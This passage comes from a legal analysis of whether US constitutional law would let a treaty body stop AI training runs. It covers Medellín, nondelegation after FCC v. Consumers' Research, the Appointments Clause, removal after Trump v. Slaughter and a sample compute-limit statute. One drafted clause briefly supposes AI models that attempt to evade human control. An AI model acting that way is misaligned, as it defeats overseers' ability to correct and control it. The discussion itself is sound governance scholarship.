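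Hollis's main objection is that the court considered only two possibilities, a political commitment and a rule that American judges can enforce, and overlooked decisions that bind the United States internationally but have no force in its courts. Hollis had never heard anyone at the meetings suggest that the decisions entirely lacked legal force. This criticism seems right. The error matters for a halt because other governments have less reason to rely on an American promise to obey the body's decisions if they believe that American courts regard those decisions as merely political.

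### Medellín and the wording of a treaty

Two years later the Supreme Court dealt with much of what Edwards had left open. In 2004 the ICJ had ruled in *Avena* that the United States had violated the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations by not telling 51 named Mexican prisoners of their rights under it, including the right to have their consulate informed of their arrest. It ordered the United States to review their convictions and sentences "by means of its own choosing", regardless of state rules that barred late claims. One of the 51, José Ernesto Medellín, was on death row in Texas for murder and had raised the issue too late under Texas law. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but the Texas courts refused to do so.

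In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Texas, though all of them accepted that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, and the majority read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. The majority found support for this reading in the Charter's only remedy, which lets a state that wins in the ICJ take non-compliance to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that there would be nothing to veto if the judgment were already law in Texas.

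The president's memorandum did not change the outcome. A president may use diplomacy and any other lawful means to comply, but only Congress can turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. Bush tried to do so alone, which went against the understanding on which the Senate approved the treaty. Justice Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority put too much weight on treaty wording that hardly addresses whether a treaty is self-executing. About 70 other US treaties send disputes to the ICJ on similar terms.

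The U.S. Supreme Court described two ways to get a different result. The president can negotiate a treaty with "language plainly providing for domestic enforceability" and get the Senate's consent, or Congress can pass a statute. No particular wording is required. Justice Stevens, who agreed with the result but thought the case was closer, cited the Law of the Sea Convention as an example of stronger language. Countries that join the convention must enforce decisions of its seabed chamber as they would orders of their own highest court. As an example of a statute, the majority cited the law on investment disputes, which requires American courts to enforce certain arbitration awards as if they were final judgments of a state court.

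Neither model would be easy to apply to an order halting training. The investment statute covers only sums of money, and the *Medellín* majority noted that courts do not generally enforce foreign judgments that order someone to do or stop doing something, as a pause order would. The Senate could also weaken strong treaty language, since it has approved some treaties on the express condition that they are not self-executing. Even a clause that satisfied *Medellín* would have to be consistent with the rest of the Constitution, as the majority noted.

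Stevens also suggested that Congress could make international judgments enforceable after a waiting period, during which the political branches could intervene. International fishery agreements, for instance, take effect only after 120 days. Such a delay would suit a planned change to a training threshold but would be too long in an emergency, since a large run can finish within a week.

### An order to stop a run in Texas

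Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and its technical body orders a pause in a training run at an American company's data centre in Texas. The US government could veto the order but supports it. The company wants to finish the run.

If the Senate has approved the treaty but Congress has passed no statute, the company will probably win. The draft's central duty, like the one in Article 94, falls on governments, so an American judge would most likely find that it is not self-executing. Like Bush, the president would favour compliance but be unable to compel it. Giving the body more formal power would not help, because an appeals court decision cited in the 2007 case note held that even a binding Security Council resolution gives Americans no enforceable rights in court without a statute.

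Suppose instead that Congress has banned runs above 10^24 FLOP by statute. The government can then stop a run above that threshold without a decision from the treaty body, so continuing the halt raises no problem under either case. But if the body orders a pause on a smaller run or lowers the threshold to 10^23, then unless Congress acts, that decision is what the D.C. Circuit called a side agreement, and the company can disregard it.

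Congress might try to cover later decisions by telling an agency to allow training only when doing so is consistent with the agreement. The Clean Air Act used almost the same wording for methyl bromide, but that did not make the parties' decisions law. A court could again hold that "the agreement" means the text the Senate approved. If the agency let a training run continue despite a decision to halt it, an outside group would struggle to stop the run and might not even have standing to sue. In the methyl bromide case, NRDC had to show that the EPA's rule was likely to injure its members. It succeeded only on rehearing, with estimates that put an individual's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. Both sides relied on the same quantitative model, and no comparable model exists for the danger of a training run.

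The same reasoning would apply to a restart. If the body approved a run but the American agency still refused permission, a statute with that general wording would not allow the developer to enforce the body's approval in court.

A more specific statute could list the types of decision that bind developers, including new thresholds, pause orders and refusals to allow a restart, and make each enforceable. That would answer the objection that Congress had left such decisions out. A court could then no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute to exclude them, as the D.C. Circuit did, and would have to decide whether Congress may give an international body that much power.

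The safer course is for Congress to authorise an American agency to issue its own order when the body acts. Nobody in the methyl bromide case doubted that the EPA's rule was law for the companies that made and used the chemical. A developer in Texas would likewise have to obey the agency's order, which the government could enforce with ordinary penalties. The risk is that the agency might decline to act, or act too late. Other governments would then depend on the agency's willingness to follow the body's decisions, and *NRDC v. EPA* suggests that American courts would not make it follow them.

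## United States: the limit on giving away lawmaking power

The nondelegation doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Yet Congress leaves many decisions to federal agencies, such as setting air quality standards and utility rates. Since 1928, the Supreme Court has allowed this when Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever carries out the statute, because it considers that person to be executing the law rather than making it.

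The Court has struck down statutory provisions under this test only twice, both times in 1935. One provision let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced beyond state quotas, without saying when to do so. The other let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with almost no guidance beyond the goal of reviving the economy. The Court has since upheld instructions as loose as to regulate in the "public interest".

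### What the Court required in 2025

The leading modern decision is *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided six to three. A 1996 statute makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the payment as a share of certain carrier revenues. The share was 25.2 percent in the first quarter of 2022. Consumers' Research, a non-profit organisation, argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit on the total raised.

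Justice Kagan's majority opinion rejected that argument. Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has complied. The statute required the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, which the majority read as setting both a maximum and a minimum. It also limited the subsidies to services that are essential, affordable and already common among residential customers. Congress must give more guidance when a decision will affect the entire national economy than when it settles a narrow technical point. But the guidance need not be numerical, and a number can be too high to restrain the agency, as a $5 trillion cap would have been for the FCC.

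Two parts of this reasoning would help defend a halt statute. First, the majority accepted that Congress could describe the subsidised services as "evolving", because technology changes and a fixed list would have gone out of date. A fixed compute limit would go out of date too. Second, the majority rejected the appeals court's view that a broad grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company might be unlawful in combination, even if each was lawful alone. A company challenging a halt likewise could not win by combining a weak complaint about a vague standard with a weak complaint about foreign influence.

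The private company, which carriers own through an association, projects the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' revenues. Its role raised a separate question, because in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the U.S. Supreme Court had struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Those producers were private persons whose interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they bound. Four years later the Court upheld a revised scheme in which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court found the FCC's arrangement similar to the revised coal scheme. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, forbids it to make policy and reviews its figures before publishing the rate. The Court accepted the arrangement even though the FCC seldom changed the figures,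 because they "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

This may be the most useful sentence in the opinion for anyone drafting a halt statute. An American agency could adopt every limit the technical body proposes, provided it was free to refuse. Treating silence as approval is riskier. The FCC's rules treat a rate as "deemed approved" after 14 days, but by then the FCC has already reviewed and published it. Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, a new threshold takes effect unless a Council member objects, so there might be no American decision at all.

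Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority but wrote separately about independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot remove at will (a restriction at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*). He asked whom the people blame when one of these agencies makes a bad decision. That question is even harder to answer for a Director-General whom the United States and China appoint together. But Kavanaugh also wrote that the nondelegation doctrine has an "even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy.

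Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Thomas and Alito, thought Congress normally has to set a tax rate itself. The carriers' rate had risen from less than 4 percent in 1998 to nearly 37 percent with no change in the statute. Gorsuch also argued that loose phrases guide an agency only where past use has given them a clear meaning. "Just and reasonable" gives real guidance on utility rates, because courts have supervised them for generations, but far less elsewhere. On this view, a statute that allowed training when it is "safe" would be open to constitutional challenge, because the word has no settled legal meaning for AI. But Gorsuch accepted in a footnote that delegation had historically caused fewer problems in foreign affairs, where the Constitution gives the president many powers directly.

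Courts would probably extend only part of this leniency to a halt. Both opinions base it on powers that the president already holds, and the president has no general power to tell a company what it may compute. Applying a limit to a data centre in Texas is domestic regulation, even if the limit comes from a treaty. The government would do best to stress national security and have Congress give the power to the president or an executive department. If Congress gave the power to the halt body, most of the argument for leniency would no longer apply, because the body has no constitutional powers of its own.

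### Neither an agency nor a company

The Supreme Court has not decided which rule governs an international body. The intelligible principle test developed in cases about federal agencies, and *Carter Coal* concerned private businesses. A halt body would resemble the coal producers in one important way, because China would help restrict the work of American developers with whom it competes. The president also could not dismiss the body's staff or rewrite its decisions. But its members would be governments pursuing a public purpose, and the United States would have consented to its powers.

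The Court's 2015 decision on Amtrak, the passenger railway, is a rough guide. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose, although Congress had declared that it was not a government agency. It relied on the government's control of Amtrak's board and the public goals Congress had set for the railway. A halt body would also have public goals, but the United States would not control it.

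If a court treated the body as private, it might strike down a statute that let the body regulate American companies, even if the statute set a precise standard. Justice Jackson, concurring in *Consumers' Research*, doubted that a separate rule against private delegation exists, since nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support one. The simplest protection is to leave the final decision with an American official, which was enough in the FCC case and in the second coal case.

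### Should courts be stricter with international bodies?

Legal scholars mainly disagree about whether courts should scrutinise international delegations more closely than domestic ones. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, the *Harvard Law Review* note, argues that they should not. It also describes the opposing view of Julian Ku, a law professor, who contends that an organisation needs democratic legitimacy for its rules to work, that international bodies lack it, and that Congress cannot give it to them because the delegation itself departs from the Constitution's structure. Ku would have courts demand an exceptionally clear statement from Congress. Curtis Bradley has proposed a milder rule, a presumption that international delegations are not self-executing, which is close to what the Supreme Court later required in *Medellín*.

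The Harvard note answers Ku by pointing to federal agencies, which also fit badly into a constitution with three branches but seem to work despite doubts about their legitimacy. This answers Ku's formal argument well. It is less persuasive on control, since the president appoints and can dismiss the head of the EPA.

The note argues that the United States can control international organisations because those that need it as a member will take its preferences into account, some treaties give it a veto, and Congress can refuse to join a badly designed body. McGinnis (2009), in *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, considers such controls crude because Congress can withdraw American support for a treaty but cannot rewrite it alone. McGinnis compares this with a president who could not dismiss the head of the EPA but could abolish the Clean Air Act. Abolishing the Act would do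 so much damage that the official could safely ignore the president on most things. The United States would face the same problem under a treaty that let a body halt AI training, since leaving over one disputed threshold would also release China from its promises.

The note distinguishes the danger of policy drift, where officials steer a policy towards their own preferences, from that of policy lock-in, where a policy stays in place after voters have changed their minds. The American veto in the MIRI draft strongly protects against drift, because the United States can block a lasting restriction it dislikes, but it gives no protection against lock-in, because a restart also needs China's agreement. The note acknowledges some tension between its claims that governments keep control of international bodies and that delegation is valuable because it constrains governments.

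Edward Swaine, the legal scholar who favours a narrow definition of international delegation, defends the practice on different grounds. According to McGinnis, Swaine accepts that international bodies are less democratic and harder to control, but thinks they serve a constitutional aim by constraining the federal government and so dividing power. This defence suits a halt fairly well, since a government that alone controlled superintelligence would have more power than any constitution could easily contain. McGinnis replies that international government usually concentrates power by ending competition between countries, and that undemocratic states influence its decisions. His point about competition has little force here, because a halt is meant to stop that competition. His point about undemocratic states is much stronger, since China would hold one of the two founding seats.

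McGinnis sets out four models that courts might adopt:

1. Administrative law model: Congress, or the president and Senate by treaty, may give an international body power with domestic effect if they do so expressly.
2. Categorical constraint: no international body may have such power, because its officials do not meet the Constitution's requirements for American officers and judges.
3. Categorical permission: no special limit applies, because the officials act under international law.
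4. Treaty model: the power is valid only if two thirds of the Senate approve it in a treaty.

McGinnis prefers the treaty model and relies on the 1794 Jay Treaty with Britain. It created commissions whose decisions on matters such as debts owed by Americans were conclusive, although the Senate had not confirmed most of the commissioners. Alexander Hamilton defended the commissions as a proper use of the treaty power. The precedent is helpful but limited, because the commissions settled existing disputes and did not regulate an industry's future conduct. McGinnis accepts that the model would also cast doubt on NAFTA's trade panels, because Congress approved NAFTA by ordinary statute rather than as a treaty.

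A categorical constraint would push states towards other means of enforcement. McGinnis gives the example of the World Trade Organization, which has no direct power in American law but can authorise other countries to raise tariffs on American goods. Exporters accept the risk of these tariffs because they gain from open trade. They would be much less willing to accept it for an unrelated purpose, so a treaty on halting AI training might face their opposition from the start if it were enforced through tariffs.

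The Harvard note objects to any extra hurdles, because critics have not shown that Congress and the president are bad at judging which delegations are worthwhile. McGinnis agrees that judges cannot easily assess each delegation, so he prefers a voting rule to case-by-case review. The drafters of a halt can avoid much of this dispute by putting an express grant of power in a treaty that two thirds of the Senate approves, which would satisfy every model except categorical constraint. Both houses of Congress will probably have to pass a statute anyway, so the added political difficulty is winning the larger majority in the Senate.

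### Laws that wait for someone else to act

Congress can also write a law that takes effect or stops applying when a specified event happens. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court upheld a law that would revive a lapsed ban on trade with Britain if the president proclaimed that France had stopped interfering with neutral shipping and Britain did not follow within three months. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a tariff law under which the president suspended duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly. Congress had made the law, and the president only found that the condition was met.

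These cases are attractive precedents because foreign governments' conduct triggered a change in American law. But those governments were setting their own trade policies, whereas a halt body would choose a number in order to limit companies, including American ones. McGinnis thinks this difference is decisive: Congress may let the president rescue certain companies if interest rates pass a set level, but not on condition that the heads of certain banks first declare that a rescue is in the public interest.

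That line is less firm than McGinnis suggests. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) the Court upheld tobacco market rules that took effect only if two thirds of the growers voted for them. The growers could only decide whether the rules took effect and had not written them. Congress could do the same for a halt by writing several limits into the statute, such as 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and letting the treaty body decide which one applies.

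*United States v. Sharpnack* (1958) goes further. A federal statute applies each state's criminal law on federal land inside that state, including offences the state creates later. The defendant had broken a Texas law newer than the federal statute, on an air base in Texas. The Court held, with two justices dissenting, that Congress had not delegated its power but had chosen to keep adopting state law. Read literally, the decision would let Congress adopt a halt body's future thresholds in the same way. But Texas's criminal law is made for its own residents by a legislature they elect, and Congress borrows it so that people on the base live under the same rules as their neighbours. A court could easily refuse to extend that reasoning to a council in which China has half the votes.

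The executive branch has resisted weaker conditions than these. The Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003 could take effect only after the president certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had made a supporting decision. President George W. Bush objected that this would give legislative power to international bodies, and treated the certification as within the president's discretion.

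### Drug lists and missile protocols

Federal drug law already comes close to what a halt would need. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, the World Health Organization can recommend controls on a substance, and a UN commission accepts or rejects the recommendation by simple majority. The decision binds each party when it receives notice, although a party has 90 days to ask another UN body to review it. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, if a treaty already in force that year requires control of a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it, and can skip the findings and procedures that apply to other drugs.

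In 2015, for example, the UN added the synthetic opioid AH-7921 to the convention's lists. The US Drug Enforcement Administration then put it in Schedule I, the strictest American category, which brings criminal penalties for unauthorised possession. The agency said the statute required it to control the drug.

Critics object that UN members are in effect writing American criminal law. The best defence is that Congress knew how the convention worked when it passed the statute, and that the Attorney General still chooses the category and issues the order. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the clause, so its survival for more than fifty years is weak evidence that it is constitutional. A halt statute modelled on it would be more open to challenge, because lowering a compute limit could stop the most valuable work of an entire industry, whereas a drug order covers one substance. The clause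 also lacks the feature that protected the FCC's scheme, because the Attorney General cannot refuse to act.

New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, drew a different objection. It created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, in which the two governments could resolve ambiguities and change the treaty's protocol, including the rules on verification. Ford (2010), in *Crying Fowl?*, argued that American diplomats would then make law with Russian diplomats rather than with the Senate. The treaty contained little guidance on how they should use this power. The Obama administration answered that the commission needed this power to administer the treaty effectively.

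Ford's objection has some merit, but the commission's power was narrow. It could not change the treaty's basic rights and obligations, although Ford doubted that this limit meant much, since the commission also helped to interpret them. It acted by agreement, so Russia could not impose anything on the United States. Its rules also dealt mainly with governments and their missiles. Ford suggested that the Senate attach conditions, including one that would stop American representatives from accepting changes to the commission's powers without the Senate's consent. The Senate approved the treaty that December by 71 votes to 26.

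The amendment clause in the MIRI draft is much broader. It covers the whole treaty, including the ban itself, and does not require the Senate to approve amendments. A condition like Ford's would fix this with few drawbacks. The Senate could consent to the treaty on the understanding that the president will submit every amendment for its approval, while technical changes would still follow the ordinary procedure.

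### Major questions

Under a related rule for reading statutes, the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not given the executive power over a matter of great economic and political significance unless the statute clearly says so. Congress can therefore satisfy the doctrine by clearly granting the power. The legal risk is greatest if a president tries to carry out a halt under an older statute that never mentions AI training.

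It was uncertain whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs. *Major Questions About International Agreements* argues that it should not govern powers connected with international agreements. Congress cannot give detailed instructions for a negotiation when another government has to accept the result, and a court that strikes down an agreement may put the United States in breach of international law. These are good reasons to give a president room to negotiate, but weaker reasons to let the president regulate American companies under vague wording, because Congress can read the finished agreement and then pass a statute.

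In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*, 2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, and that the connection between tariffs and foreign affairs does not "render the doctrine inapplicable" (quoted in Reason, 2026).

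Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on the doctrine (King, Farah and Clark, 2026, *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*). Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but wrote separately. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. The dissent argued in part that courts had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, according to *Docket 24-1287*. Kavanaugh had made the same point in *Consumers' Research*. Three justices therefore rejected an exception for tariffs and three favoured one for foreign affairs, so neither view had a majority.

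*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment written before the tariff decision, correctly suggested that challengers might more easily find five votes by arguing about what a statute means than by invoking the nondelegation doctrine. The same approach could threaten a president's order to halt training under emergency powers, which would face the three justices who applied the major questions doctrine to tariffs and three more who read the same statute narrowly without it. A new statute should therefore expressly authorise each power, including the powers to change the limit, stop a run that was lawful when it began and refuse a restart.

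### A standard for moving the limit

Suppose Congress wants American law to follow the treaty's limit without giving away its own power. It could enact these clauses:

1. No one may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or above any other limit in force under this Act.
2. When the treaty's technical body proposes a new limit, the Secretary of Commerce shall adopt or reject it within 30 days and publish the reasons.
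3. The Secretary may adopt a lower limit only after finding that developers can use that much less computation to match the test results of a 10^24 FLOP run at the time of this Act.
4. The Secretary may adopt a higher limit only after finding that independent tests over two years detected no attempt by comparable models to evade human control, and that safeguards against serious misuse have worked.
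5. No limit may fall below 10^23 FLOP or rise above 10^25 FLOP without a further Act of Congress.

This would very probably satisfy the majority in *Consumers' Research*. The policy is clear, the boundaries are specific, and a court can check whether the Secretary made the required findings. The technical body only proposes, as the coal boards did in the scheme the Court upheld. The clauses should also satisfy the dissenters fairly well. Gorsuch approved of the tariff law in the 1928 case because the president could change the rate only within numerical bounds and after finding specific facts. Clauses 3 to 5 follow that pattern and avoid the word "safe".

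Congress would have to update the numerical bounds as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, a result that initially takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. In the third year it would fall below the floor, and Congress would have to vote again. A floor of 10^22 would last for about four years, but it would let the Secretary restrict much smaller projects.

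Clause 2 is too slow for the Director-General's emergency changes, because a large run could finish before the Secretary decides. Congress could let the Secretary adopt an emergency limit immediately, for no more than 30 days, after finding in writing that a run under way would otherwise finish. An American official would still make the decision, and the same floor should apply.

Under the MIRI draft, the Secretary can reject a proposed limit with little trouble if the United States also vetoes it before it takes effect. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, other governments could adopt the limit anyway. The Secretary could still lawfully refuse to apply it, but the United States would then breach the treaty.

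A shorter clause might ban any run above "the limit set by the technical body". It would match the treaty exactly, but no American official would make the final decision and the statute would set no boundaries. The government would have to rely mainly on *Sharpnack*, and the D.C. Circuit's reluctance in *NRDC v. EPA* to treat international decisions as law suggests that judges would be uneasy with such a clause.

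A developer who wants a restart would fare worse under the sample clauses. The Secretary can raise the limit only after the technical body proposes it, so China could keep the American ban in place by blocking the proposal. The developer would argue that Congress had given a foreign government power over American law. The government could reply, as it could about the treaty itself, that refusing to lift the ban adds nothing to what Congress enacted.

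## United States: who may exercise executive and judicial power

A statute can set a precise standard and still give power to someone the Constitution does not allow to hold it. Article II of the US Constitution gives the executive power to the president and sets out how the government must choose its officers. Article III reserves the judicial power for courts whose judges hold office for life. The Director-General of an international body that could halt training, or a Chinese inspector in Texas, would hold office under neither article. A developer could therefore object to a decision because of who made it, whatever the standard behind it.

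### Who counts as an officer

Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the president nominates the principal officers of the United States and the Senate must approve them. Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint inferior officers, who generally work under a principal officer. The Clause does not cover ordinary federal employees.

The Supreme Court set the modern test in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about the Federal Election Commission. Leaders of Congress had chosen four of the commission's six voting members. The Court held this unconstitutional because the members exercised "significant authority" under federal law. They could make rules, sue to enforce the law and decide who was eligible for public funds. Their power to investigate and gather information did not count as significant authority, since Congress could have given that work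 to one of its own committees.

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Court confirmed that an officer must also hold a continuing position. The administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) met both requirements, because they held career posts defined by statute and issued decisions with findings and remedies. SEC staff had selected the judges but had no power to appoint officers. Raymond Lucia, an investment adviser who had challenged his judge's appointment, therefore won a new hearing before a different official.

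The Director-General in the MIRI draft seems to meet both requirements. The post has a four-year term and passes to a successor with the same duties, and its holder can change limits that companies must obey, which is rule-making. An inspector who can refuse a training run also has a good deal of authority. In 2007 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, described an officer's authority as power to bind private parties or the government for the public benefit, and included granting government licences among its examples. An inspector whose signature a company needs before training does something very similar.

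An inspector's position is less clearly a continuing one. In *Auffmordt v. Hedden* (1890), an importer disputed customs' valuation of some goods, and the government picked a merchant to help reappraise them, with a result that bound both sides. The Supreme Court held that the merchant was not an officer because he served in one case and had no lasting duties. A treaty could try to copy this by requiring a new inspector for every run. But the Office of Legal Counsel warns in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that Congress cannot escape the Clause by letting a long-standing post expire and then renewing it. If someone must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP for as long as the treaty lasts, a court could reasonably treat the job as continuing even if the people change weekly.

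The bigger obstacle for a challenger is that the Appointments Clause covers only officers "of the United States". The Office of Legal Counsel reads this to mean positions that are part of the federal government for constitutional purposes. Courts ask who created the body and who controls it, as they did with Amtrak. The United States would share control with China over a body that could halt AI training. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that members of Puerto Rico's financial oversight board were not officers of the United States, even though Congress had created the board, because their powers were mainly local.

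On this reading, neither the Director-General nor a Chinese inspector needs an American appointment. But the office's position has shifted. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that the Clause does not reach people outside federal employment. It argued that even the broadest phrases in *Buckley* could not extend the Clause to them, since the Court had relied on *Auffmordt* and a similar older case without suggesting that it was overruling them. In its 2007 opinion the office called part of that analysis an error, and in its 2025 opinion it played down the disagreement and treated the two earlier opinions as largely consistent. These opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch favour a wider definition that would cover every federal civil official with a continuing statutory duty.

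The 2025 opinion also limits what a government could gain by winning this argument. If a federal law gives federal authority to someone outside the government, it can still be challenged as an unlawful delegation, as in the coal cases.

The inspector who represents the United States at a data centre would hold a federal job, and the power to approve or refuse a training run is probably significant authority. The safest course is therefore for the head of a department to appoint the inspector as an inferior officer. If the inspector only carries out a superior's decisions, the inspector may be an employee rather than an officer, as the Office of Legal Counsel says of line law-enforcement agents. The American member of the Executive Council would almost certainly be an officer, because the 2007 opinion counts the authority to speak and act for the United States towards other nations among the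 powers of an office. A president who sent an informal envoy to cast the American veto would invite a legal challenge without gaining any benefit.

### The dispute over chemical weapons inspectors

Lawyers argued about much of this in the 1990s, when the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention lets inspectors from an international Technical Secretariat visit chemical plants, and it lets any member state demand a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 10,000 American sites could face routine inspection, most of them privately owned.

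Yoo, then a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) that these inspectors would hold federal power without a federal appointment. He reasoned that, like federal agents investigating crimes, they would choose sites, enter them, examine documents and interview staff. Their power over an unwilling owner would come from federal law, because the bill to carry out the convention made it illegal to refuse them entry. No American official could choose, instruct or dismiss them, so voters who disliked how they used their power would have nobody to hold responsible.

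The Justice Department replied that the inspectors were not officers of the United States because they held no federal position. Yoo thought this would make the Appointments Clause trivially easy to evade. Congress, he argued, could have saved the Federal Election Commission by giving its powers to Common Cause, a campaign group, or let the American Bar Association run courts-martial. His objection is a good one, but the examples only partly support it, because other limits on what Congress may hand to outsiders would probably block both arrangements even if the Clause did not apply.

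Another reply is that the inspectors act under international law, with authority from all the member states. This explains well enough why an inspector may report to other governments that the United States has broken the convention, but not why a factory owner in Ohio must let the inspector in. As Yoo pointed out, that duty comes from an American statute.

The best answer is that American officials take part in the inspections. Yoo, writing while Congress was still considering the legislation, acknowledged that American officials would accompany the inspectors but thought this gave them no control over the search. The Act that Congress passed later in 1998 gave American officials a larger role. A US government body must authorise each inspection, and an FBI agent accompanies each team. If the owner does not consent, the government has to seek a warrant. The president may also refuse an inspection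 that could threaten national security, a power that is hard to reconcile with the convention. Under these rules, an American official decides whether anyone has to let the inspectors in, although the inspectors themselves are still not accountable to American voters.

Yoo suggested other remedies that would be useful for a halt. Inspectors could enter sites under contracts with the owners. Or the government could promise not to use the inspectors' findings in prosecutions, while remaining free to use them to show whether the United States was complying. Contracts would suit large data centres, which are few and easy to identify, but would not help with a hidden site whose owner refuses to sign one.

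A chemical weapons inspector observes and reports, which is close to the information-gathering that *Buckley* allowed, but an inspector under the MIRI draft decides whether a training run may start. The 1998 Act is therefore a strong precedent for monitoring data centres but a weak one for letting a foreign official refuse a licence.

### Removal after *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By statute the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the restriction was unconstitutional. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935),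 which had upheld the same restriction for the same agency.

Chief Justice Roberts began from the constitutional text, which gives the executive power to one president. He reasoned that no president can carry out the laws alone, so others must use the president's power to help. They answer to the president only if the president can dismiss them. Roberts found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments, and in a 1926 decision about a dismissed postmaster. He rejected the premise of *Humphrey's Executor* that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". When an agency carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, he wrote, it exercises executive power.

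The opinion classifies three kinds of FTC work as executive: making binding rules, deciding cases against companies in-house, and suing in the government's name. A halt body would make a binding rule if it changed the compute limit for American developers, and would decide a case if it paused one company's training run.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The Constitution mentions removal only through impeachment, and in the dissenters' view the founders held a wider range of opinions on the subject than the majority allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports the dissenters' prediction that the questions the majority left open would cause "chaos" for lower courts and agencies. One of those questions is the limits of executive power, which the majority declined to define.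 The majority also left open the possibility that a different rule applies to some functions traditionally handled outside the executive branch.

The Court recognised one such function the same day in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Five justices refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued, because she had not received proper notice of the charges against her or a chance to answer them. The majority also concluded that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, because the Federal Reserve continues the tradition of the national banks of 1791 and 1816, which were independent of the president. Justice Barrett, in dissent, objected to deciding this so early in the case, especially as the government had not disputed it.

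*Cook* offers little support for a halt body. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only loosely connected with monetary policy. If the exception might not cover such powers even for the central bank, it is unlikely to cover a regulator of AI training. The Jay Treaty commissions, the nearest founding-era tradition, would not help much either, because they only settled claims.

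### An official the president cannot dismiss

The president chose the FTC's members, the Senate confirmed them, and the president could still remove them for serious failings, but that was not enough control. The president would have much less control over the Director-General in the MIRI draft. Because the Council acts by consensus, the United States could block an unwelcome appointment, but China could block a dismissal. In the version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the United States would have one vote in fifteen. If the Director-General's decisions bound American companies directly, it is hard to see how those decisions could satisfy the reasoning in *Slaughter*.

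The strongest reply is that the case concerned domestic offices. The Supreme Court said its holding covered officials within the president's "general administrative control", and it referred throughout to subordinates who use the president's power. The Director-General would not be subordinate to anyone in Washington and would use powers pooled by several states. The opinion does not deal with treaties. A rule against any international official whom the president cannot dismiss would also be far too broad, since it would cover the judges of the International Court of Justice.

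That reply is probably right as long as the official's decisions bind only the United States as a state, but it is much weaker once Congress tells American courts to enforce them against a developer. The official is then carrying out an act of Congress against a private party, which is how the majority described executive power. An earlier Supreme Court decision, *Printz v. United States* (1997), supports this view. The Court struck down a law that made state officials run background checks on handgun buyers, reasoning in part that Congress could shatter the unity of the executive by having people outside the president's control carry out federal law. It ruled this way even though state officials, like the international official, are not federal officers. Nobody has yet tested these arguments on an international body, so any prediction is uncertain.

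A court that found a violation would also have difficulty choosing a remedy. When a limit on the president's power to remove an official is unlawful, the Supreme Court has usually struck out the limit and left the agency in place. That remedy would not work here, because an American judge cannot give the president power to dismiss a treaty organisation's official. The obvious alternative would be to deny the official's decisions any force in American law. The United States would then still be bound under international law but unable to comply at home until Congress acted.

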